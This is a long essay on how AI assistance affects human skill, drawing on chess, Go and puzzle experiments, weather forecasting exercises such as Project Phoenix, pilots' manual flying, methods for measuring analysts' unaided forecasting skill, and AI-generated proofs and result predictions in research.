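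A forecasting office could build a similar tool from its own records. If it stores analysts' first forecasts and base rates, it can learn which mistakes they tend to make, such as using too broad a set of past cases, and the AI could address those mistakes directly. The office should judge the tool by how well analysts later forecast without it, because in the exercise experiment, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned.

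### Flagging an important decision

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared two kinds of help in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 players with master titles. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged such moments as important. The players also played some games without help.

Both kinds of help improved results. Showing players the best move improved that move more than a flag did, but they then made more mistakes and took longer on later moves. After a flag, they also played better on later moves. Expert players gained more than 70% as much from flags as from seeing the best move, while weaker players gained less.

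The researchers call the later decline the "uncharted waters" effect. They attribute it partly to reduced effort, but the players moved more slowly, and players who had merely stopped trying would probably have sped up. The best move may have led players to positions they didn't know how to handle. Those positions may also have been harder than the ones they would have reached on their own, so the decline isn't clear evidence that they reasoned less well.

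A chess engine recommends the move that is best if followed by perfect play, which most people can't manage. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of different strengths would continue. Their AI then recommended the move that should give the particular player the best result. In a study of 20 players and 600 games, these recommendations improved the results of weaker and intermediate players, and worked as well as the engine's best moves for strong ones. The study did not test whether anyone learned to play better without help.

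Forecasters could face the same difficulty when they update their forecasts. An analyst who adopts an AI's 60% forecast without understanding it won't know how much to change it when a new inflation report arrives. A slightly less accurate forecast built on a simple base rate might be more useful, because the analyst could update it without help.

A forecasting tool could flag that the question's terms exclude emergency cuts, or that a news story has just changed the AI's forecast by more than ten points, without giving the direction. But noticing what matters is part of the skill, and a flag does this for the analyst. A fair test would therefore have analysts forecast without flags after working with them.

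### Letting people choose when to get help

In a 12-week trial, Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani trained chess players with AI and then tested them without it. The 216 players belonged to chess clubs, and about half were 18 or younger, according to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. Everyone trained on the same app. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project page, explains that the app flagged important positions and, after the player moved, either confirmed that the move was best or showed a better one. A randomly chosen group also had a button that showed the best move at any time.

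Players with the button improved by 30% over the 12 weeks, and those without it improved by 64%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Players with the button pressed it about 5 times per game in the first week and 11 times in the last. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the gap between the two groups was still there weeks after training ended.

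Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made success less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to games played, 24% fewer games would have lowered the 64% gain to about 49%. Less practice could therefore explain nearly half of the gap, and the rest would come from learning less in each game.

More skilled players were no better protected than others, though more motivated ones lost less. Players knew that they were relying on the button too much. 40% of those who had the button picked "no tips" when asked what training they would choose in future, making it the most popular answer. Telling analysts that an AI may weaken their skills is therefore unlikely to be enough to protect them.

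This trial is unusually strong evidence that a design choice can affect unaided skill, because the researchers assigned the button at random, followed people for months and tested them without AI. But every player had flags and instant feedback, so the trial can't show how much the flags helped. Glessmer notes that both groups learned more than club members who did not take part, but those members may have been less keen. The trial supports locking the AI's forecast until trainees have recorded their own, rather than trusting them not to look.

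An office could also charge for help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* tested this with 124 American adults, who had to put six objects in order using five clues. During practice, some could ask an AI for the correct position of one object at a time. A solved puzzle earned one point, and the researchers charged either 0.10 or 0.18 points per request, chosen at random.

| | No AI | Expensive help | Cheap help |
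|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person during practice | – | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Seconds per puzzle afterwards, alone | 92 | 87 | 112 |
| Increase in objects placed correctly per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |

Afterwards, the three groups were equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap help were slower, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that they asked for more help and improved less is weaker, because both results were significant only by a lenient standard (a one-sided test with a 10% threshold).

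The comparison between people who asked for help and people who didn't is weaker still, because they weren't randomly assigned to those groups and 42 of the 75 who never asked had no AI to ask. Those who asked went on to place 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who never asked.

After the researchers accounted for initial ability, the number of requests for help did not predict improvement, but people who spent a larger share of their time working before they asked tended to improve more. That effect was barely distinguishable from zero (95% interval 0.002 to 0.246). If the relationship is causal, making analysts wait for the AI's forecast might help them learn more than charging them for it would.

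People may also choose badly when they decide which of their past decisions to review. Riedl and Bogert's *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* studied 52,000 players on an online chess platform, which a later version of the paper, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), identifies as Lichess. Players there can have a powerful chess engine analyse their finished games. They were far more likely to request this analysis after doing well, but their play improved after feedback on failures and got worse after feedback on successes. The players chose when to get feedback, so the feedback may not have caused these changes.

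Many of a forecaster's worst scores reflect bad luck. Instead of reviewing only those, an office could review a random sample of questions and the ones where the analyst and the AI disagreed most.

### Questions and evidence without a forecast

Withholding the answer altogether leaves the analyst to choose a reference class and commit to a number. *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* (2025), a plan for a study of an AI tutor, lists types of question that such a tool could ask. Adapted to the rate cut, they might include:

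- What exactly would count as a cut at this meeting?
- What are you assuming about inflation?
- Which past meeting is the best counterexample?
- If you are right, what should happen to bond prices this week?

There is little evidence that questions alone build skill, and Ming's pilot with a model that withheld answers did not test this. Hints have a mixed record. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students in the Turkish school who used Bastani and colleagues' hint-giving tutor thought they had done better on the exam than the control group, but they had not.

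Giving people information without a recommendation looks more promising. Buçinca and colleagues note that in earlier research, including Gajos and Mamykina's, people learned from an AI's explanations when it left out its recommendation. They also propose a tool that points out a factor the person may have overlooked, such as that cardio exercise helps with weight loss, without recommending a choice.

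For the rate cut, such a tool could show what happened at all 24 meetings, the exact terms of the question and the best evidence on each side. The analyst would save hours of searching but still have to decide which meetings to compare. But the AI could reveal its answer through what it selects. If it listed only the seven meetings after a similar rise in unemployment, most analysts would end up near 57%, because four of the seven ended in a cut.

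An analyst who uses the AI's evidence sheet to reach 58% and then sees the AI's forecast of 60% might also take the agreement as confirmation, though both numbers come from the same evidence. A researcher explains in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that people reading chest X-rays with AI made this mistake, treating the AI's opinion as independent of their own even though both were based on the same image.

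### When the AI stays silent

The same researcher reports that people were less accurate with an uncertain AI than with no AI. That suggests showing the AI's answer only when it is likely to be right, an approach computer scientists call selective prediction.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 hospital clinicians. Each clinician assessed nine real cases of severe breathing difficulty, which could come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. They assessed the first three without AI. For the other six, some saw all of an AI's predictions, while others saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of its wrong ones. The table covers only predictions that the researchers had marked for hiding.

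| | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the rise in unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed significantly more conditions. Their overall accuracy was 55%, not significantly lower than the 62% they achieved alone.

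The researchers used the true diagnoses, not the AI's confidence, to choose which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong prediction and added a few correct ones (about 11% of those hidden) to make the test more realistic. A real system would have to estimate when it was likely to be wrong, and would probably hide more correct predictions and show some wrong ones.

When the AI gave no prediction for a condition, clinicians may have assumed that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that they understood a missing prediction didn't mean this. The AI often gave predictions for some conditions and not others, which may have drawn attention to the ones it mentioned. The share of missed conditions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used such tools before, and by only 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the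 experienced users also differed in other ways, such as being older and more often physicians.

Jabbour and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, in which the AI either showed its whole answer or withheld it, and withholding it reduced the harm from the AI's errors. Perhaps a forecasting tool should also show either its whole forecast or none of it. Suppose five politicians are competing to lead a party, and the AI gives one a 40% chance and another 25%, but shows no number for the other three. An analyst might give those three less than the remaining 35% between them. The tool could avoid this by withholding the whole forecast. The office could also check whether outcomes without an AI forecast happen more often than its analysts predict.

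### Learning from a superhuman AI

Professional Go players offer the most encouraging evidence that people can learn from a machine that beats them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the move KataGo would have chosen. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and other strong programs followed.

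Players can't consult an AI during a professional game, so this is a measure of unaided skill. They could have memorised the AI's moves, but several results suggest that they did more than that:

- The roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved.
- Play improved between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games had left all previously recorded sequences by move 21.
- Players responded better when an opponent had just departed from the AI's preferred moves.

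Players also became better at playing new moves. Before 2016, the first move in each game that departed from all earlier games scored 0.61 points lower on the researchers' quality index than other moves. Afterwards, the difference was 0.09 points.

The study has no comparison group of players without AI, and it didn't record how individuals trained. But a sharp rise after decades of little change is hard to explain without AI. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) offers similar evidence from an earlier period in chess. It used the gradual spread of chess computers to show that players improved when they could practise against one. However, the computers didn't make typically human mistakes, so players missed practice in dealing with those mistakes.

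Go players can study the AI's answers between games, but they have to play without it, with their reputation and income at stake. A forecasting office could copy this by having analysts forecast without the AI and later work out why its forecast differed. The AI's forecast could be useful feedback because a single outcome gives so little information about how likely the event was. For an event with a 60% chance, an AI with a typical error of 10 percentage points estimates that probability as precisely as the average of 24 outcomes of similar events. This holds only if the AI's forecasts aren't consistently too high or too low, an error that would eventually become clear from the outcomes.

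But learning from the AI could also make analysts' errors more like the AI's. Suppose it reduces an analyst's typical error from 0.15 to 0.12 but raises the correlation with the AI's errors from 0.3 to 0.6. The analyst's own forecasts would be better, but the best mix of the two forecasts would have a squared error only 8% lower than the AI's, compared with 13% lower before. An office that wants its analysts to catch the AI's mistakes should therefore track both their accuracy and how closely their errors match the AI's.

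## Regular practice without the machine

Weather forecasters have worked with improving computer forecasts since the late 1950s, much longer than anyone has worked with an AI that forecasts world events. By the 1970s some of them worried that colleagues were forgetting how to forecast. Weather offices have since tried scoring forecasters against the computer and making them forecast without most of its output for a week or two.

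### Snellman's warning

In the 1970s, US weather forecasters received computer forecasts of the whole atmosphere and statistical estimates for particular places, such as a 30% chance of rain in Reno. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, Snellman (1977), who ran scientific services for the National Weather Service's western region, described how a forecaster could come to work, accept these numbers, put them into words and go home without using any knowledge of meteorology. He called the spread of this habit "meteorological cancer". Forecasters had little reason to resist it, because managers usually criticised them when they departed from the computer and were wrong, but seldom praised them when they were right to do so.

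Some managers wanted people to handle only the first few hours of each forecast and leave the rest to the computer. Snellman objected that forecasters who accept the computer's answer until a crisis are like athletes who never practise before an important game.

The evidence that forecasters had lost skill was weak. In Chicago, the share of correct forecasts slipped for about six years and then recovered. Snellman suspected that forecasters had become reluctant to overrule the computer, but accepted that the data couldn't establish this.

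In response, Snellman's region started a competition in December 1975. Each week it compared every office's rain probabilities with the computer's for the same places and times, and ranked the offices by how much they improved on the computer's Brier score. Over the first winter, which covered about 12,800 forecasts, the forecasters' score was 12% better than the computer's. The improvement was 19% for the first 12 hours, 11% for the next 12 and 7% for the 12 after that. Every office beat the computer, with improvements ranging from 8% to San Francisco's 23%.

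Snellman reports that the forecasters' lead beyond the first 12 hours was larger than ever before. The competition may not explain all of that increase, because the result comes from one winter, there was no comparison region, and the set of places had changed. The forecasters also saw the computer's numbers throughout, so the results show how well they forecast with its help. They suggest that people try harder when someone measures what they add.

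Forecasters relied more and more on computer models. *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process*, by Stuart, Market and colleagues, summarises discussions among forecasters in 2004. Some said that producing graphics and text could take more of their time than working out what the weather was doing. Novak found that forecasters at the US Weather Prediction Center still improved on raw model output over two decades, though they did not beat the best automatically corrected forecasts.

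### Project Phoenix

Early in 2001, a weather office in Winnipeg tested whether its forecasters could still manage without computer models. *Project Phoenix* (McCarthy, Purcell and Ball, 2007) describes how three forecasters spent two weeks preparing public forecasts for Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba at noon and in the late afternoon. They could see no model output except the text of an automated forecast, produced by software called SCRIBE, which they tried to improve using observations such as radar, satellite images, surface readings and weather-balloon measurements. Their colleagues went on producing the official forecasts with every model available.

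The Phoenix team beat the automated forecasts, as the organisers had hoped, and also beat the official ones. Met Mar's *Prévision au Canada. Les méthodes traditionnelles supérieures aux modèles* (2002), which summarises a newspaper story, reports an error score of 4.1 for the team and 6.5 for the regular forecasters, covering temperature, rain, wind and other elements. The team's score was 37% lower. The summary is not fully reliable, since it mentions two forecasters working without model help, whereas the organisers describe three who began from SCRIBE's text.

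The office repeated the experiment a few months later with the same result, then made a one-week version part of every forecaster's training. More than a dozen further groups took part, including one of senior staff and one of recent graduates. McCarthy and colleagues report that every group clearly beat the automated forecasts and did at least slightly better than the official ones. Canada's national weather service later adopted the training.

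The forecasters with less information did better, which is odd because the regular staff could have ignored the models and used the same observations. The organisers blame overreliance on the models. In *Minding the Weather*, a book review written after he retired, McCarthy says that forecasters had become too dependent on models, which hurt their performance. A forecaster with a dozen model maps to read may spend little time on the radar, even though it is often the better guide to that afternoon's weather.

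The result has other possible explanations. The Phoenix teams knew they were in a contest, and may have tried harder or had fewer other duties. The office also built its own scoring system for the project, and a team that knows how it will be scored can aim for a good score. An experiment could test these explanations by giving a second team the same contest, duties and scoring, but with access to all the models. The organisers don't describe such a team.

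Nobody in these accounts tested whether the training lasted by scoring the same people without models a year later. The closest evidence is that the official forecasts improved considerably after 2001, according to Purcell and Carlsen, who worked at the same office. They credit both the revival of short-term forecasting methods and the detailed scoring that the office introduced at the same time. If the regular forecasters were improving, the Phoenix teams' lead should have shrunk, and Met Mar reports that it did over the first four runs, but an unusually lucky first run would have produced the same pattern.

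### Where people could beat the computer

The Phoenix teams won on forecasts for the next day or so. People had much less to add to longer-range forecasts, where today's observations matter less. The Winnipeg office fully automated its forecasts for days three to five in 2001, and many of its meteorologists complained that they could do better. The office offered to score any changes they proposed, but nobody formally accepted for more than three years.

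In autumn 2004 Dave Carlsen, who had the office's best scores that year, agreed to try. For ten weeks he revised the automated forecasts for five cities, with full access to models from several countries. A colleague also wrote a crude program that used no meteorology but corrected SCRIBE's most obvious biases, such as forecasting sunny skies too often. The staff nicknamed it the "Very Idiotic but Potentially Embarrassing Routine".

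| Days three to five | Carlsen | Crude program |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 495 | 748 |
| Share that were improvements | 72% | 76% |
| Effect on error in cloud forecasts | −57% | −54% |
| Effect on error in temperature forecasts | −6% | −18% |
| Effect on error in precipitation forecasts | +7% | +1% |
| Effect on total error | −4% | −9% |

Carlsen mostly succeeded where he was correcting a known bias, which a program could also do. He did worst on rain and snow, where only 27 of his 75 changes improved the forecast. In a 2002 survey, the public had ranked rain and snow as the most important part of a forecast. These results cover one person in one autumn, but the season favoured him because SCRIBE was usually at its worst then.

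An office that forecasts world events could run the same comparison. If analysts improve on the AI's forecasts only by lowering slightly inflated probabilities for unlikely events, a formula can make that correction, and the office needs analysts for other work.

### When AI beats the official hurricane forecast

AI has changed the contest most in hurricane forecasting. *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (WPLG Local 10, 2026) reports that in 2025 AI predicted storms' paths better than the official US forecasts at nearly every range, and the official forecasts came second. The gap remained in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) shows that, up to early September, Google DeepMind's model predicted paths better than the National Hurricane Center in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, by as much as 30% at five days, and predicted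 storm strength about as well. Google DeepMind (2026) calculates that its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* says the official forecast is more skilful than any single model. That may be true over a longer record, but it doesn't fit the path forecasts of the last two seasons.

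Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, notes that the Center's forecasters began using DeepMind's model in 2025. Their forecasts of storms' paths were still less accurate than the model's, so they would have done better by copying it. They were partly being reasonably cautious, because nobody could know in the new model's first season that it would turn out to be the best. That caution is harder to justify by the end of 2026.

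This makes one lesson of Phoenix risky today. Jay Anderson, an Environment Canada meteorologist quoted by Met Mar, said its main benefit was persuading forecasters not to trust the models too much. That improved the forecasts in 2001. If a hurricane forecaster came back from a week without AI determined to trust it less, they would probably make the five-day forecast worse.

People may still be able to add more to short-range forecasts than to longer ones. Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026), whose forecasters took part in Phoenix, launched a weather model in May that combines AI with conventional methods. *Advancing Global Weather Prediction at ECCC Using Spectral-Nudging-Based Hybrid NWP-MLWP Modelling* (Separovic, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department's current hybrid models bring negligible improvement in the first 72 hours, which includes the range where the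 Phoenix teams won. But conventional models have also had 25 years to improve, so a Phoenix team might lose today even to a conventional model.

Forecasters still do work that a comparison of storm tracks doesn't measure. Lowry (2026) points out in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that other AI models don't all perform as well as DeepMind's, so forecasters have to decide which to believe. They also check whether a model started from bad data, decide when to issue warnings, and explain the danger to the public. In *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication*, Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022) expect these tasks to make up more of the job as people edit fewer forecasts.

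Working from observations trains forecasters to notice when a model's initial conditions are wrong, but it does little to prepare them to explain risk to a mayor. Before setting an exercise, an office should therefore decide which tasks it will still need people to do. Analysts of world events would probably benefit most from practice in reading a question's exact terms, choosing a base rate and spotting evidence the AI has missed, because they need those skills to catch its errors.

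### Manual flying

Some of the forecasters who met in 2004 suggested that meteorologists should become "forecast managers", leaving routine work to the computer and stepping in at critical moments, as airline pilots do. The obvious objection, as in Snellman's comparison with an athlete, is that forecasters who rarely practise may not be ready when they are needed. Aviation has the same problem, so US rules bar airline pilots from flying passengers unless they have made three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft, or in an approved simulator, in the previous 90 days.

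In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when the workload is low. The agency had found an increase in manual handling errors and was concerned that constant use of the autopilot could leave pilots slow to recover an aircraft in trouble. The alert was only advice, and in 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand, so it is hard to tell whether the advice helped.

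The best evidence that practice maintains skill comes from comparing pilots who practice different amounts. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The researchers didn't assign pilots to routes, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The study also measured how well pilots controlled the aircraft, but the earlier research on pilots' skill retention found that their reasoning decayed more.

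Forecasting offices could copy the 90-day rule by requiring each analyst to make a set number of unaided forecasts every quarter. Neither the weather nor the aviation evidence shows how many would be enough.

### Measuring unaided skill

Regular unaided forecasts also let an office check whether its analysts are getting worse, but it needs a great many of them. To compare average Brier scores in two periods, the number of questions needed in each is roughly

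n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²,

where s is the standard deviation of the score on a single question and d is the decline the office wants to detect. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real decline of that size. If s is 0.2 and d is 0.02, n is about 1,570. At the 65 questions a year that tournament volunteers averaged, one analyst would need 24 years for each period.

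Most of the noise comes from the outcomes, so it helps to subtract the AI's score on the same question. Suppose an analyst forecasts 70% and the AI forecasts 80%. The analyst scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, a gap of 0.40 due only to the outcome. Relative to the AI, the analyst is 0.05 worse if it happens and 0.15 better if it doesn't, a gap of 0.20. If this halves the standard deviation to 0.1, the number of questions needed falls to about 390.

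An office could also measure the squared distance between the analyst's forecast and the AI's, without waiting for questions to resolve. Suppose the AI's typical error is 0.10 and the analyst's rises from 0.15 to 0.21, which adds about 0.02 to the analyst's Brier score. If their errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve, the office could detect the change with about 150 questions.

| Measure | Questions per period | Main weakness |
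|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 1,570 | Luck and question difficulty hide real changes |
| Brier score minus the AI's | 390 | A better AI makes an unchanged analyst look worse |
| Squared distance from the AI's forecast | 150 | Penalises an analyst for knowing something the AI doesn't |

The weakness in the second row is serious because offices replace their AI often. If a new version improves the AI's Brier score by 0.02, analysts whose skill hasn't changed will appear to have declined by 0.02, which is the size of decline the office is trying to detect. Keeping an old version for comparison helps for a while, but its information goes out of date. A group of similar analysts who don't use AI is a better comparison if the office can afford one.

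The distance measure gives an early warning, which the office should then check against outcomes. It works only if the AI stays the same and analysts forecast alone.

Most offices can realistically reach 390 questions only by pooling their analysts' forecasts. If twenty analysts each forecast 20 questions a year, with no overlap between them, the office would have 400 scores, enough to detect an average decline but not to tell whose skill has declined. If all twenty answered the same 20 questions, the office would learn much less, because one surprising event would worsen everyone's score at once.

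Weather offices find this much easier. In Snellman's competition, each office produced more than 1,400 scored rain forecasts in one winter. Forecasts for neighbouring hours and places tend to be right or wrong together, so these were equivalent to fewer than 1,400 independent forecasts, but still far more than an analyst of foreign elections could make.

As with first forecasts, the office should choose the unaided questions at random and base some pay on the results, so that a lack of effort doesn't look like lost ability. It should also allow normal working time for these questions.

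### Practice on past questions

Analysts who copied Phoenix and spent two weeks forecasting elections and wars might have to wait until the following year for their scores. If they forecast past questions instead, the office can score them immediately because it already knows the answers.

The analyst should see only what people knew at the time. For the 2011 question about a lethal clash in the South or East China Sea, the office would supply an archive that ended on 1 September 2011. The analyst would count earlier clashes, read that summer's news, record a probability and immediately see the outcome. Opening the archive a month at a time would also let the analyst practise updating a forecast. At 15 minutes a question, an analyst could finish 390 questions in under 100 hours.

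Past questions also make a fairer test. The office can split a large set in two at random, give half its analysts the first set now and the second next year, and give the other analysts the sets in reverse order. If both groups' unaided scores are worse in the second year, harder questions can't be the reason.

This only works if the analyst doesn't know or find out the outcome:

- **Memory.** Most analysts remember who won a US presidential election. Obscure questions are safer, and the office should drop any that an analyst recognises.
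- **Searching.** An ordinary web search will return later articles, so the archive has to be closed.
- **Selection.** Someone who knows that a clash occurred may fill the archive with signs of tension. A program that collects every article matching fixed search terms, without regard to the outcome, avoids this.
- **The AI's own knowledge.** A current AI may have learned the outcome in training. For comparison, the office should use forecasts that an AI recorded at the time.

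Analysts get little practice at finding sources when they work from a closed archive, and they can't go into much depth in 15 minutes. They can also still draw the wrong lesson from a single bad result, so they should review their results in batches of about fifty and look for patterns, such as base rates that are regularly too low.

No study cited here has tested whether practice on past questions keeps forecasters' skills sharp. The argument for it is that people can make a forecast, see the outcome and learn from it hundreds of times a year, which isn't possible with live questions.

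### When the stakes are real

Phoenix put the public at little risk, because the regular office kept issuing the official forecasts. An office that instead acted on its analysts' unaided forecasts would be relying on less accurate ones. With a typical error of 0.15 for the analyst and 0.10 for the AI, the expected Brier score on each such question would rise by 0.0125. The loss of accuracy would be greatest with the analysts who most need practice. If an analyst's error had grown to 0.25, the score would rise by 0.0525, about half the total score of a top forecaster.

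Running the two forecasts in parallel avoids this, as it does under the forecast-first procedure. The main drawback is then staff time, since one unaided week each quarter takes about 8% of an analyst's year. Practising on past questions also takes time, but an office can schedule it for quiet periods, much as the aviation guidance favours manual flying when the workload is low.

Some jobs need safeguards even when the exercise runs in parallel with the AI. In a hurricane forecasting exercise, for example, the person who decides whether to evacuate a town should still have the best model, and a colleague should watch the AI's forecasts throughout. The practising forecaster also needs a way to warn them, since someone working only from observations may be the first to notice that the storm has turned.

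## Research judgment when AI does the research

Research requires several skills, and AI can now supply some of them. Researchers may therefore lose their judgment in one part of the job, or never gain it, even if they keep practising the others. They can also wait years for a project's results, whereas a weather forecaster practises one main task and learns the answer the next day.

### A proof whose main ideas came from AI

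On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight, such as the layout that joins a group of towns with the least cable. For decades, computer scientists had looked for a method that always finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the network's size.

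In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes three researchers' account of their work. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. The problem they worked on was already famous, so choosing it took little judgment.

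Verifying a proof requires knowing where such arguments tend to fail, and simplifying it requires seeing which steps are unnecessary. Researchers have traditionally learned to do both by constructing proofs themselves, but here the AI constructed the proof.

Other researchers still do more of the creative work. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) is about finding the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. Its author chose the problem and proved a special case, and GPT-6 Astra extended the result to all networks. Talking with a colleague then gave the author a hunch about how to solve a related problem. The AI quickly wrote up the first step and identified the main remaining obstacle.

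Both accounts come from the researchers themselves, who may misjudge how much they contributed. Both accounts also describe successes, and researchers seldom publish accounts of AI ideas that failed.

### What AI does and how people learned it

The right-hand column of the table describes how researchers have usually picked up each skill.

| Part of research | What AI can now do | How people usually learn it |
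|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Propose experiments and extensions of published work | Seeing over several years which projects led somewhere |
| Searching the literature | Find and summarise earlier work | Reading papers in full and following up their references |
| Predicting a result | Estimate an effect from the study plan | Guessing, then running the study |
| Running the analysis | Write the code or construct the proof | Doing it by hand and fixing mistakes |
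| Checking it | Rerun calculations and verify formal proofs | Finding errors in their own and colleagues' work |
| Deciding what it means | Draft an interpretation | Defending an interpretation to sceptical colleagues |

*Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* (2026) used AI in its literature review and then compared every cited result with the original source. This check catches invented or misreported results, but it can't reveal an important paper that the AI never found. A researcher who has read widely in the field might notice the omission.

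Computers can check many mathematical proofs, but people may still not understand them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with computer-checked proofs. Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had understood almost none of them. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, found much of the proof unclear and complained that it mentioned earlier work without explaining its relevance.

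A computer check shows that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. Someone still has to confirm that the statement is the one people wanted to prove, work out why it is true and decide where else the method might apply.

Empirical research has no equivalent of a computer-checked proof, though AI can find many possible errors. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had an AI rerun the calculations behind 4,452 published economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy could overturn an article's conclusion or change only the last decimal place in a table. Somebody therefore has to decide which ones matter, which is hard for a person who has never traced an error through an analysis.

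### Predicting what a study will find

A researcher who can predict results well can avoid wasting months on an unpromising experiment and is more likely to notice when a surprising result is a mistake. AI systems have also become good at predicting results.

Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. They had GPT-4, a model from 2023, answer as various Americans would after seeing different versions of the experimental material. Its predictions were the differences between the simulated groups' answers, and they were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. Accuracy remained high on studies that were unpublished when the model's training data ended, so memorization alone can't explain it.

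| What was predicted | AI result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 469 effects in 70 survey experiments | GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects | Pooled human forecasts were about as accurate |
| 606 effects in 15 very large studies | Weaker correlation | Pooled expert forecasts did about as well |
| Effects in one study of emotions and gender | Correlation of 0.89 | 0.87 for 119 experts together |
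| Which version of a neuroscience summary gave the real result | 81% right | 63% for neuroscientists |
| 862 effects in 21 economics papers | Median error of 0.053 standard deviations | None |
| 269 changes to machine-learning systems | Direction right 82% of the time | None |

The third row comes from *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024). The paper also found a gain in aided performance, with people predicting the results better when they could consult a GPT-4 chatbot. The neuroscience test comes from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024), with figures reported in Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*.

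These human comparisons all involve older models. In Byun and Wilder's more recent test, people predicted the results of 43 social science experiments more accurately than GPT-5 did, which is a reason not to assume that AI is ahead everywhere. AI may also predict groups better than individuals. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that AI "digital twins" don't yet reproduce the views of the particular people they are meant to imitate.

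Predicted effects can correlate strongly with real ones and still be far off in size. The economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A researcher who used such predictions to plan a trial would recruit too few people, because detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many. Bickley also reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

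The economics result comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), in which Vivalt gave AI models the plans for studies whose results appeared only after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect in the other papers.

Vivalt asks what researchers gain from running a study if an AI can already forecast its result well. In most cases they still gain a lot of precision. After Vivalt removed the part due to chance variation in the studies, GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was 0.0145. A simple trial with about 140 people in each group would be equally accurate, and one with 1,000 in each group would have a squared error about one-seventh as large. A few papers that the AI forecast badly dominate its average error. Its typical error is smaller, but a decision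 maker can't be sure in advance which forecasts are bad.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how much an idea would improve or worsen a machine-learning system. Predictions from the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for 49% of the variation in outcomes. Under a simple statistical model, running the idea it rated highest would on average bring about 70% of the gain from the best idea. The test may have been easier than a real choice, because the researchers asked for half of the ideas to make the system worse, while a laboratory usually chooses among ideas that are all meant to help.

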